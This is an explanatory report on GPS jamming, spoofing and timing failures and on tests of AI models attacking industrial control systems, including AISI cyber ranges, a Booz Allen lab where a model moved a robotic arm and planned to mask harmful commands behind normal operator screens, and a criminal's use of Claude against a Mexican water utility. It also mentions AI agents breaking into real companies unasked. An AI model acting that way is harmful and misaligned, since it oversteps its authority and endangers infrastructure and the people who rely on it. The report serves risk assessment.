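GPS receivers can fail together because they all depend on the same faint signals from space. Airlines that fly near war zones now encounter interference with those signals every day, and two experts think such interference contributed to a crash that killed at least 38 people. The US Air Force, when it ran GPS, also broadcast the wrong time from its satellites by mistake.

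### How a receiver works out its position and the time

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) makes the distance wrong by about 300 metres, which is how far light travels in that time. An error of one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) makes it wrong by about 30 centimetres.

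With a perfect clock, a receiver would need only three distances to find its position. But the cheap clock in a phone isn't nearly accurate enough. If it runs one microsecond fast, every satellite seems 300 metres too far away. For each satellite, the receiver therefore uses this equation:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A GPS receiver solves for four unknowns: its latitude, longitude, height and clock error. Signals from four satellites give it the four equations it needs. It therefore also gets the time, usually to well within a microsecond, without an atomic clock of its own.

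Many users rely on GPS only for the time. Phone masts use it to take turns transmitting, so that they don't interfere with each other. Grid operators use it to compare electrical measurements from substations hundreds of kilometres apart, and banks use it to record when each transaction happened. CISA's *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020) concludes that a clock accurate to between 65 and 240 nanoseconds would be enough for all critical infrastructure. Many users could manage with a much less accurate clock.

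### Why the signals are easy to drown or imitate

GPS signals are sent with about the power of a couple of light bulbs and travel more than 20,000 kilometres, according to *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a signal sent with equal power from 20 kilometres away would arrive about a million times stronger. Receivers can detect the faint GPS signal by searching for a pattern stored in their memory, but enough radio noise will still prevent them from finding it.

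Civilian GPS signals are also easy to imitate, because their format is public and they carry no digital signature. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, began offering signed data in July 2025. A suitable receiver can use the signature to reject invented data, but the signature doesn't help against jamming, and an attacker may still be able to record and replay genuine signals.

Jamming is usually obvious because the position disappears from the screen. A spoofed receiver instead shows a false position that can look completely normal. Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this in two field trials.

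In June 2012, researchers sent false GPS signals from several hundred metres away to a small helicopter drone hovering at White Sands, a military test range in New Mexico. The signals made the drone seem to be rising, so its autopilot took it down, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. A year later, the same group sent false signals to the 65-metre yacht White Rose of Drachs in the Mediterranean, with its captain's permission. The ship's instruments showed it drifting off course, no alarm sounded, and the crew, trying to correct the apparent drift, steered the yacht off its real course.

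Both trials had the owners' cooperation, and in the second, the group's equipment was on board the yacht. The trials proved that spoofing could steer a vehicle, but not that someone could do it to an unwilling target from far away. The yacht was also in open water. Near a coast, the crew might have noticed that the land they could see didn't match their GPS position.

### The 13-microsecond error of January 2016

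The 2016 error came from GPS's own control system. GPS keeps its own time, which differs from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time, by a whole number of seconds plus a tiny remainder. The satellites broadcast the numbers that receivers need to calculate the remainder. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues report in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that 15 satellites broadcast the wrong numbers on 25 and 26 January 2016.

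The calculation takes a starting value and adds a rate of change multiplied by the time since a reference date. The faulty data had a starting value of −13.7 microseconds, a rate of change of about 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds per second, and a reference date of 11 May 2014, 625 days earlier. Over 625 days, or 54 million seconds, that rate adds about 0.7 microseconds, giving a total of −13.0 microseconds. The correct remainder was a few nanoseconds.

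In iTnews' *Satellite failure caused global GPS timing anomaly*, a physicist said at the time that a 13-microsecond error could put a position off by almost four kilometres. The arithmetic is right, but navigation was unaffected because receivers measure distances with GPS time, which was still correct. They use the faulty numbers only to convert GPS time to UTC.

The US Air Force traced the problem to ground software and said it arose when staff removed the oldest satellite, SVN 23, from service, according to RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016). The malfunction, which involved no attack, spread because staff send new data to each satellite about once a day. Over eight hours, these routine uploads put the faulty data on one satellite after another.

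The operators didn't notice until users complained. The first satellite began broadcasting the error at 23:26 UTC, and the Air Force confirmed the problem at 07:49 UTC the next morning. After finding the cause, the operators corrected all 15 satellites in about an hour and a half.

Receivers could have rejected the faulty data, because it was almost two years out of date and such data is normally valid for six days. Every point on Earth also had at least one satellite in view that was sending correct data. Kovach and colleagues found that many receivers did reject the faulty data, but many others used for precise timing did not.

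Phone companies were among the worst affected. Charles Curry, head of the British timing company Chronos, described "about 12 hours of problems" in BBC's *GPS Error Caused ’12 hours of problems’ for Companies*. One company's timing equipment raised nearly 2,500 alarms, according to GPS World's *World dodges GPS bullet*. An alarm doesn't necessarily mean calls failed, because good timing equipment can run on its own clock for a while instead of relying on GPS.

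RNT Foundation's *US Govt* (2016) lists other effects that users reported to the US government. These involved broadcasters in Europe, and public-safety radios and aviation ground systems in the United States. The power industry also detected the error in many of its receivers. The foundation campaigns for a backup to GPS, so it has a reason to publicise such problems, but its list came from the US Coast Guard. The list mentions no injuries or power cuts.

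The error affected some users more than others because they need different levels of accuracy. Mobile networks whose masts send and receive in turn on the same frequency typically need clocks accurate to within about 1.5 microseconds, so 13 microseconds was far too much. On a 60-hertz power grid, the same error shifts a measurement by about 0.28 degrees of the alternating current's 360-degree cycle, roughly half what a common accuracy standard allows. EU rules introduced in 2018 let high-frequency traders' clocks be off by up to 100 microseconds.

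A larger error could have hurt the power and finance industries as well. Checking the date wouldn't have caught wrong numbers with a current date. Kovach and colleagues recommended testing new data before sending it to the satellites, along with better monitoring.

### Denver and Dallas in 2022

A single transmitter can disrupt GPS over a large area, even by accident. In January 2022, a faulty transmitter near Denver's airport disrupted GPS for 33 hours, according to CISA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference* (2022). On the ground, the interference reached about 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres). Aircraft at up to 36,000 feet lost GPS as far as 230 nautical miles away, which is about the farthest a radio signal from the ground can reach a plane at that height before the Earth's curve blocks it.

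Pilots were the first to notice the interference, and railways and operators of communications towers also detected it. Service in several sectors got worse, but there were no accidents or injuries. Many of the affected systems had another source of time. Federal investigators eventually found the transmitter and had it shut down.

Aircraft near Dallas Fort Worth airport lost GPS in October 2022. Early reports put the disruption at 44 hours, but researchers at Stanford University later estimated about 24. Nobody found the source, and the interference stopped by itself.

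London Economics' *Staying on Course* (2024) compared flights and road traffic during both events with those on other days. Flight delays and cancellations were close to normal, although Dallas closed a runway. The researchers found no increase in road congestion or crashes. Pilots had switched to ground-based radio beacons and landing systems. Many got GPS back after landing, so the interference may hardly have reached drivers in Dallas or Denver.

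The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives a more alarming account. Its blog post *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* calls both events attacks and says that spoofing at Dallas delayed more than 230 departures. CISA's account of the Denver event is more convincing, because investigators found the transmitter and concluded that it was broadcasting by accident.

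The two accounts of Dallas may be compatible. The airport had roughly 900 departures a day in 2022, and about one US flight in five runs late on an ordinary day, so about 180 departures would be late without any interference. An increase to 230 isn't dramatic. GAO's certainty that there was an attack is harder to understand, since nobody found the source.

Ground equipment made a big difference. In April 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia, the airport's only international route, because of GPS interference. Tartu is much smaller than Denver or Dallas, but it had no suitable ground-based system for pilots to use instead, and the flights stopped for about a month while the airport installed one. London Economics did its study for the RNT Foundation, which wants more investment in such backups, but the contrast with Tartu doesn't depend on the foundation's views.

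A passenger plane in the US nearly hit a mountain in 2019 because of GPS interference, according to RNT Foundation's *DHS Report on Denver Jamming*. GAO's *GPS Disruptions* reports that US transport officials identified 196 possible incidents between January 2020 and May 2022, or about seven a month, though their process missed some of the available information. Some small European countries now record far more each month.

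### Aircraft and ships near war zones

Armies jam and spoof satellite signals mainly to stop drones and missiles, but the interference also affects civilian aircraft and ships. It became a serious problem for them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Estonia and Finland blame Russia for the jamming around the Baltic, and Moscow denies it, according to *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*.

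Latvia's air traffic company recorded a steep rise in GPS interference, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). Hunt gives figures for Finland from the Finnish transport agency.

| Country and period | Reports of GPS interference | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia, 2022 | 26 | 2 |
| Latvia, 2023 | 342 | 29 |
| Latvia, 2024 | 820 | 68 |
| Latvia, 2025 | 1,276 | 106 |
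| Latvia, January–April 2026 | 379 | 95 |
| Finland, 2025 | 1,704 | 142 |
| Finland, January–February 2026 | 421 | 211 |

GPS interference has clearly become far more common since 2022, but it is hard to tell whether it is still increasing. Latvia's count for early 2026 was 5% lower than a year before, while Finland's monthly average was about 50% higher than in 2025. Two months of data are too few to show a trend, and the countries may count incidents differently.

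Benoit Figuet, whose company SkAI Data Services tracks interference, told Hunt that it affects around 900 flights a day worldwide. That is roughly 1% of airline flights. Counts based on pilots' reports miss most cases. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a regional report from the UN's aviation agency with 10,497 reports of spoofing in 21 months. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected about 41,000 flights in one month of 2024.

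Most of these flights land safely. Aircraft also carry inertial navigation, which works out a position from the plane's own movements, and pilots can use radar and ground beacons. But false GPS data can spread to other equipment on board. A plane's terrain-warning system may sound "pull up" when the plane is thousands of metres above the ground, and some pilots switch it off to silence the false alarms.

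Ron Hay, who heads an international federation of pilots' associations, told Hunt that passengers needn't worry about their safety, but that pilots may stop trusting the warnings. A false alarm at cruising height does no damage, but a pilot who has heard dozens of them may react too slowly to a real one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a similar concern and says that lost trust in these systems can be difficult to regain.

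Ships have fewer backups and often sail close together. They also broadcast their GPS positions to each other, so a ship with a false position can mislead others nearby. Windward, a company that tracks shipping, estimated that interference affected about 970 ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf in June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected GPS interference.

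### The Azerbaijan Airlines and New Mexico crashes

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku to Grozny, in Russia, lost GPS as it approached its destination. Fog made it hard to land using ground beacons instead. After two failed landing attempts, the pilots decided to return to Baku. The plane then lost its main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan during an emergency landing, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board.

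GPS interference contributed to the crash by delaying the landing, though such interference doesn't make a plane's controls fail. Ramsey Faragher, chief executive of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told Hunt that without the interference the plane would very probably have landed an hour earlier. Figuet agreed that it had kept the pilots from landing but was not the main cause. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russian air-defence missiles fired at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the plane and caused the crash.

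Without the missiles, the interference would probably only have forced the plane to return to Baku. Humphreys went further in UT Radionavigation Lab's *GNSS* (2025), saying that at least one fatal accident in Europe had interference "as a primary cause". He didn't name the accident. If he meant this one, Figuet's description fits the evidence better, especially given Putin's admission four months after Humphreys' remark.

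In May 2026 an air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico before dawn, killing two pilots and two nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area and had warned pilots. When the crew lost GPS, a controller gave them headings to follow and got the military to stop, according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so controllers let the jamming resume, and the plane crashed shortly afterwards.

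John Cox, a retired airline pilot, said that losing GPS shouldn't be enough to cause a crash and that other factors must have been involved. Pilots who can see a runway should normally be able to avoid a mountain, although that is harder in the dark. The renewed jamming might have mattered if the crew were relying on a GPS-based terrain warning. Investigators had not determined a probable cause by late September, according to AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, so it would be wrong to attribute the four deaths to jamming.

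Both crews lost GPS when they already had less room for error than usual, because of fog in Grozny and darkness and mountains in New Mexico. The thousands of uneventful flights through interference are good evidence that losing GPS alone rarely brings down an airliner, but weaker evidence about flights where something else is also wrong.

### Attacks on ground networks

A satellite system also depends on computers on the ground, which attackers can reach without a radio. The clearest case involved a communications satellite, not GPS. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers used a badly configured remote-access system to get into the network that managed Viasat's KA-SAT internet service. They then sent commands that erased part of the memory in tens of thousands of customers' modems.

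The attack on Viasat did not harm the satellite, but people across Europe lost their internet connection. In Germany, the wind turbine maker Enercon could no longer monitor or control about 5,800 turbines remotely, though they kept generating electricity on automatic settings. Viasat sent out almost 30,000 replacement modems. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of trying something similar against the National Time Service Center, China's official source of time. The ministry alleged that the agency had spied on the centre's staff through their phones from 2022 and later broken into its computers. It said the attackers used 42 hacking tools and tried to reach a high-precision timing system. The allegation comes from a rival intelligence service, which said it had stopped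 the intrusion and did not describe any disruption to the time.

The 2016 error suggests what an attacker who managed to get into GPS ground control might achieve. Wrong data could reach half the satellites within hours, exposing users around the world at once. But users would complain, as they did in 2016, and the operators could send out a correction. The damage in the meantime would depend on whether the false data passed the receivers' checks and how long the operators were locked out.

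### What AI could add

Jamming and spoofing require a radio transmitter that can reach the receivers, so software alone can't do either. The Denver transmitter affected about 27,000 square kilometres on the ground. Covering the United States without Alaska and Hawaii would take about 300 like it, even if their areas fitted together perfectly. To jam the whole country, an AI system would need people to install those transmitters, or control of suitable existing ones.

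Some transmitters are connected to the internet, and an attacker might be able to take them over. Most would be poor GPS jammers because they are built for other frequencies. The Denver accident shows that a few could still jam GPS, but each would affect only its own area, and investigators could trace it.

AI could do more to disrupt systems that rely on ordinary computers. Besides ground control, these include receivers connected to a network and correction services, which send data over the internet that lets surveyors and farm machinery find their position to within centimetres. An attacker who broke into a correction service could give all its customers slightly wrong positions. A tractor might then leave crooked rows, but the error could be more serious for a vehicle that relied on the service to stay in its lane.

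AI could also help people who already have a transmitter. Jamming takes so little skill that a chatbot would hardly matter. Spoofing is harder, and help with the software could let more people do it. AI could likewise help more people forge the text messages sent between pilots and controllers, which lack strong protection against forgery. According to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an attacker could send a plane a false message cancelling its clearance. A language model could make the wording more convincing, but someone would still have to transmit it.

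No published account of the incidents above reports that AI played a part in them. There is better evidence that AI helps against interference. In Ukraine, some drones use trained image-recognition software to keep following a target when jamming cuts their link to the operator or GPS. Engineers also train models to detect spoofing from signs such as an unusually strong signal or a sudden jump in the receiver's clock, but these models may miss a kind of attack that wasn't in their training data.

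For US aviation, the more immediate problem is a lack of monitoring equipment. GAO found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all jamming and spoofing as it happens. Tools for continuous monitoring exist, but FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a major obstacle to getting them. The agency therefore still has to wait for a report of interference before it can investigate.

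## Tests of AI models against industrial control systems

An AI system can't jam GPS without a transmitter, but it might break into the computers that support GPS, a fleet of cars or a heart-implant service. Apparently no one has published a test in which a frontier model tries to break into a pacemaker, a car fleet or a GPS ground station. The closest tests are on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories, power stations and waterworks. In one test, AI models moved a real robotic arm, although people had to approve every dangerous step first.

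### How an attacker reaches a machine

The lowest level of an industrial network consists of controllers, small computers that open valves, start motors or trip circuit breakers. Supervisory software, known as SCADA, sits above them and lets operators monitor the plant and send commands. Engineers call both layers operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the IT in the company's offices. A well-designed plant has firewalls between OT and IT, but few plants cut the connection completely, because managers want production figures and engineers want to work remotely.

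Many attackers start on an office computer and work towards the controllers one machine at a time. Some controllers execute any correctly formatted command that reaches them, like the computers on a car's internal network. But the attacker still has to know which commands would do damage. Stopping a random pump may only set off an alarm and start the backup pump.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats knowing how to cause such damage as the main barrier. It reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are typing their operational technology (OT) problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from what the models learn. That could happen only if AI companies train on those conversations, which many business contracts rule out. But models can also learn much of the same knowledge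 from textbooks and equipment manuals.

### The Cooling Tower range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a cyber range called Cooling Tower, a simulated network where researchers can safely run and score attacks. The range involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts with access to the network and must do the rest by itself.

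In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says that the model got stuck on the IT part, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it could attack the controllers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed before reaching the controllers.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on an office network, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the April version. AISI estimates that the office attack would take a human about 20 hours.

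Both versions had the same name, so anyone who knew only the April result would have underestimated the model within weeks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

Given three successes in ten attempts, the model's long-run success rate on this range could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If it is 30%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. In a real plant, though, the first failed attempt might alert the staff and make the next one harder.

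Nobody defends the network in Cooling Tower, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI describes its ranges as small and undefended, and says the results don't show how models would perform against real, defended systems. The results may also understate what models can do, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might do better.

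### Later models on better-protected networks

AISI doesn't seem to have published a Cooling Tower result for any later model, but it has tested newer models on a harder office network. Those tests matter for OT because the earlier models failed in the office part of Cooling Tower.

The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI gave it much stronger security and didn't plant a route for attackers to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research computers in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

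Most criminals could afford these costs. But the models had some advantages that a criminal might not have. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the range's router also gave the models a shortcut past the outer computers. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to its alarms.

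Another test suggests that newer models have become better at breaking into systems but not much better at avoiding detection. The AI security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also says Astra consistently exploited serious flaws but had no success against fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, since the two organisations can mean different things by "hardened".

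*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 computers. Some of the networks had traps or active defences. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through a network, and 46.3% with detailed hints. The systems often set off the traps or failed partway through a long attack, and Liu and colleagues concluded that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. GPT-5.5 is older than either Astra model, so that conclusion may already be too reassuring.

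Commenting on the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he didn't think the test proved that they could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. Anyone can download and run these models, and their developers can't disable an attacker's copy.

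### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, tested two unnamed models from leading AI companies on real machinery. Its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitates a factory and contains hundreds of IT and operational technology (OT) devices, including controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The firm published its preliminary findings on 6 October 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

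The models achieved all eight objectives that Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In another run, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it.

In a third run, which involved the SCADA software, a model tried to change what operators saw on their screens. It detected that the attempt had failed, diagnosed the cause and succeeded on a later attempt. It also found that one computer already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Anyone who takes over that computer can send commands to all 14 devices, which makes it a possible source of common-cause failure.

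The model inferred that it could send harmful commands while the operators' screens showed normal operation. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that this was only an inference and that no real operator was deceived. This matters because operators might notice a strange noise or a gauge that didn't match the screen.

The models got little information about the factory. Help Net Security says they received only the network's boundaries, while InfoCom says they also received general directions. Both say the models received no source code or technical documents.

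People had to approve each exploit (use of a security flaw) and each action that could have a physical effect. Approval isn't technical help, but a person who can reject a bad idea may save the model from a mistake. The rule also makes the 16-minute figure harder to interpret. An attacker's model wouldn't have to wait for permission, so it might work faster, but it might also go wrong sooner.

Some defences worked, though the models often found another way. Firewalls and separate networks slowed the models down, one controller rejected a stop command at first, and a motor set to local control wouldn't start remotely. Local control can be a strong safeguard if nobody can change the setting over the network. Neither account describes security staff trying to force the models out.

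The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. Their main advantage was speed, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. An attacker with no specialists would benefit most, since a government with its own industrial control experts might only save time.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises security assessments and other services for industrial companies. The firm also sells a product meant to lure attacking AI agents away from real systems, and launched it alongside a separate report on AI attackers. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the firm says its countermeasures reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests.

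Booz Allen chose the factory, the defences and the objectives, so a score of eight out of eight partly reflects how difficult it made the test. That isn't a reason to doubt that the arm moved, but an independent team would have to repeat the test on other equipment before anyone could say how many real factories are vulnerable to the same methods.

### Frenos's attack plans

Another security company, Frenos, tested whether models could plan an attack on industrial systems. In the same month as Booz Allen's report, it announced that the best models had produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), the study covered ten unnamed models and targets such as the software that monitors water treatment.

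Of the 16,980 tests Frenos ran, only 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, while 13,884 tested individual decisions and 576 were simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Success rates for complete plans varied widely.

| Models | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| The three best models | 89.5–92.9% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9–31.9% |
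| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The 90% figure therefore describes three of the ten models. It is also unclear how much the differences are due to skill, because a capable model could score low by refusing to plan an attack. Removing such a model's safeguards might raise its score a lot.

Frenos gave the models information about each target, so they didn't have to find it themselves. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. For example, a plan might begin with logging in as the plant's chief engineer without explaining how to get the login, which could be the hardest part. Even if the later steps are right, only someone who already has that login, such as a dishonest employee, could use the plan. How much these gaps weaken the 90% figure depends on whether Frenos counted such plans as workable.

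Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told reporters that better software around the models could have improved their results. That is plausible, since the tests used a fairly simple setup. But Frenos sells security, and the company itself said the study didn't show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

An earlier contest is useful because the company that built the AI didn't choose the challenges. In October 2025, an agent called CAI came sixth among more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour industrial-security contest run by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and was briefly in first place. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and they stopped it after 24 hours.

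Competitors in the contest solved puzzles, for example by analysing malicious software and recordings of industrial network traffic. CAI used every hint available, and people fetched the challenges, entered its answers and sometimes gave it a little guidance. Its result is good evidence that AI can understand industrial systems, but the contest didn't require CAI to break into a working plant.

### Planning, access and physical effect

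These tests measured different things. Someone can judge an attack plan on paper, but whether an attacker gets access depends on the passwords, firewalls and people in a particular network. The physical effect then depends on the machine, including its safety devices, which may not be connected to the network.

| Test | Target | Defences | Human help | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
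| Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial network | No active defenders | Access at the start | Completing all seven steps |
| Zero Energy | Simulated office network without machinery | Automatic protection, but nobody responding | Network connection at the start | Controlling the research computers |
| Booz Allen | Laboratory factory with real equipment | Firewalls and automatic protection | Approval of exploits and physical actions | Eight objectives chosen by the firm |
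| Frenos | Supplied descriptions and simulations | Not a test of live defenders | Information about the target | A plan judged workable |
| Dragos contest | Puzzles and recorded data | None to overcome | Hints and some guidance | Correct answers |

A model can score high on planning and still have a low chance of causing harm, because the later steps of an attack can also fail. In a hypothetical case where 90% of plans are workable, 30% of those lead to access and 20% of the intrusions have the intended physical effect, about 5% of attempts would succeed. Multiplying Frenos's 90% by AISI's 30% wouldn't give a real estimate, because the two organisations tested different models on different targets.

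Only Booz Allen's test physically affected real equipment, and the effect was harmless. The model identified the arm's safety zones and limits before making a controlled movement. To injure someone, an attacker would need a person within the arm's reach and a movement that the safety system allowed or failed to stop. To destroy a boiler, an attacker would similarly have to overcome its relief valve, which opens under pressure regardless of the computer's commands.

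Sabin notes that unexpected commands or network traffic can disrupt industrial equipment, so a failed attack might still stop a water plant. An AI agent exploring a network could also disturb a controller without any plan to damage it.

### What carries over to implants, cars and GPS

The results on office networks apply best to pacemakers, vehicles and GPS, because implant manufacturers, carmakers and satellite operators all have employees, passwords and ordinary servers. A model that can work its way through Zero Energy might also get into some of these organisations' networks, especially if nobody is watching for intruders. What it could do next depends on what the organisation's systems can control.

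A model that got into Biotronik's servers couldn't reprogram a pacemaker if, as the company says, its implants accept no long-distance commands. A model that got into Subaru's employee website could have unlocked cars. A carmaker's update system most resembles the trusted computer in Booz Allen's laboratory, because both can send instructions to many machines.

The published example closest to a connected car or home monitor is a heat pump. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that CAI found exposed login details for Ecoforest equipment and gained remote control of heating settings. They describe the test as semi-autonomous in one place and as free of human intervention in another, so it is unclear how much the agent did alone. The weaknesses were still there more than 120 days after the team first told the manufacturer. As with the Kia and Subaru flaws, an attacker could misuse remote functions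 that the manufacturer had built in.

The industrial tests are much less informative about attacks on the implant itself. None of them included a short-range radio link, so they don't show whether a model could help an attacker who had a suitable transmitter near a patient.

Many industrial controllers also differ from implants in using publicly documented protocols, which AI models can learn during training. Implant makers keep their radio protocols secret, and a good score on Cooling Tower doesn't show how much AI would speed up decoding them. Researchers could measure that speedup safely with used implants in a radio-shielded laboratory.

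Cars fall in between. The gateway between a car's internet connection and its brakes does a similar job to the firewalls in Booz Allen's factory, so the models' success in moving between zones is relevant. But each car design has its own messages and safety checks, such as those that made the Jeep's computers ignore some commands at normal speeds. Signed updates are another obstacle, although ways around them, such as stealing the manufacturer's signing key, might begin with an attack on an office network.

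An AI model trying to disrupt GPS would target the ground control system and would have to get past the people guarding it. The Cooling Tower test had no such defenders, and the Zero Energy test had nobody to respond to alarms. A model that got in would also have to hide the disruption from users around the world, who noticed a GPS timing error in 2016.

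## AI in real attacks and in unauthorised actions by AI agents

Attackers have used AI models in real break-ins. In July 2026, hackers stopped a water plant in Minnesota and a small power plant in Britain, but there is no well-documented case in which AI was behind an attack with physical effects. Also in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real companies during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those companies.

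### A data thief at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data, including civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, which had run the industrial-security contest, to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' report *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

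The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. One of Claude's scripts was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. Dragos thinks AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours, although the methods were already well known.

In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the office network and the control systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment. Although the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and hadn't told Claude anything about it, Claude recognised what the gateway was for and rated it an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation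 and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

This case belongs to the attack route, even though Claude identified the gateway, because a person had started the break-in and wanted it to go further. The thief was looking for records and, without Claude, might not have known what an industrial gateway was and could have ignored it. With Claude's help, the thief was trying to log in to it within hours.

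In AISI's first Cooling Tower tests, the models got stuck in the office part of the network. In Monterrey, the attacker got through the office network but couldn't get past an ordinary login. If one of the passwords had worked, Claude might also have helped the attacker work out which commands could do damage.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough without monitoring. However, the password held in Monterrey. Dragos has less to gain from reporting that it hasn't seen real attackers use AI that can disrupt infrastructure by itself. It also says that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

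### The warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on Siemens S7 industrial controllers. According to the warning, the attackers search the internet for poorly protected controllers, then use AI to write scripts that look like ordinary monitoring software but can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targeted models include safety controllers, which are meant to stop machinery before it hurts someone.

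The agencies call this "an active threat", but they think the attackers are probably still studying targets and testing tools so they can disrupt plants later. The advisory reports no shutdown, damage or injury and doesn't name the attackers.

It is also unclear whether the attackers have already changed anything in a working plant. The agencies list writing data to controllers among the attackers' current activities, but elsewhere describe it as a future step. They don't say how many sites the attackers have reached or how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

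The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to write such scripts. This is plausible because the attackers rely on known flaws, missing or default passwords, and public information about the controllers. For the same reason, owners can block much of this activity by taking controllers off the public internet and setting passwords.

### Water and power plants that stopped

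On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack hit the control systems of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the water plant in Braham went offline and that the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, so staff operated them manually. Maple Plain kept its water running but declared a local emergency.

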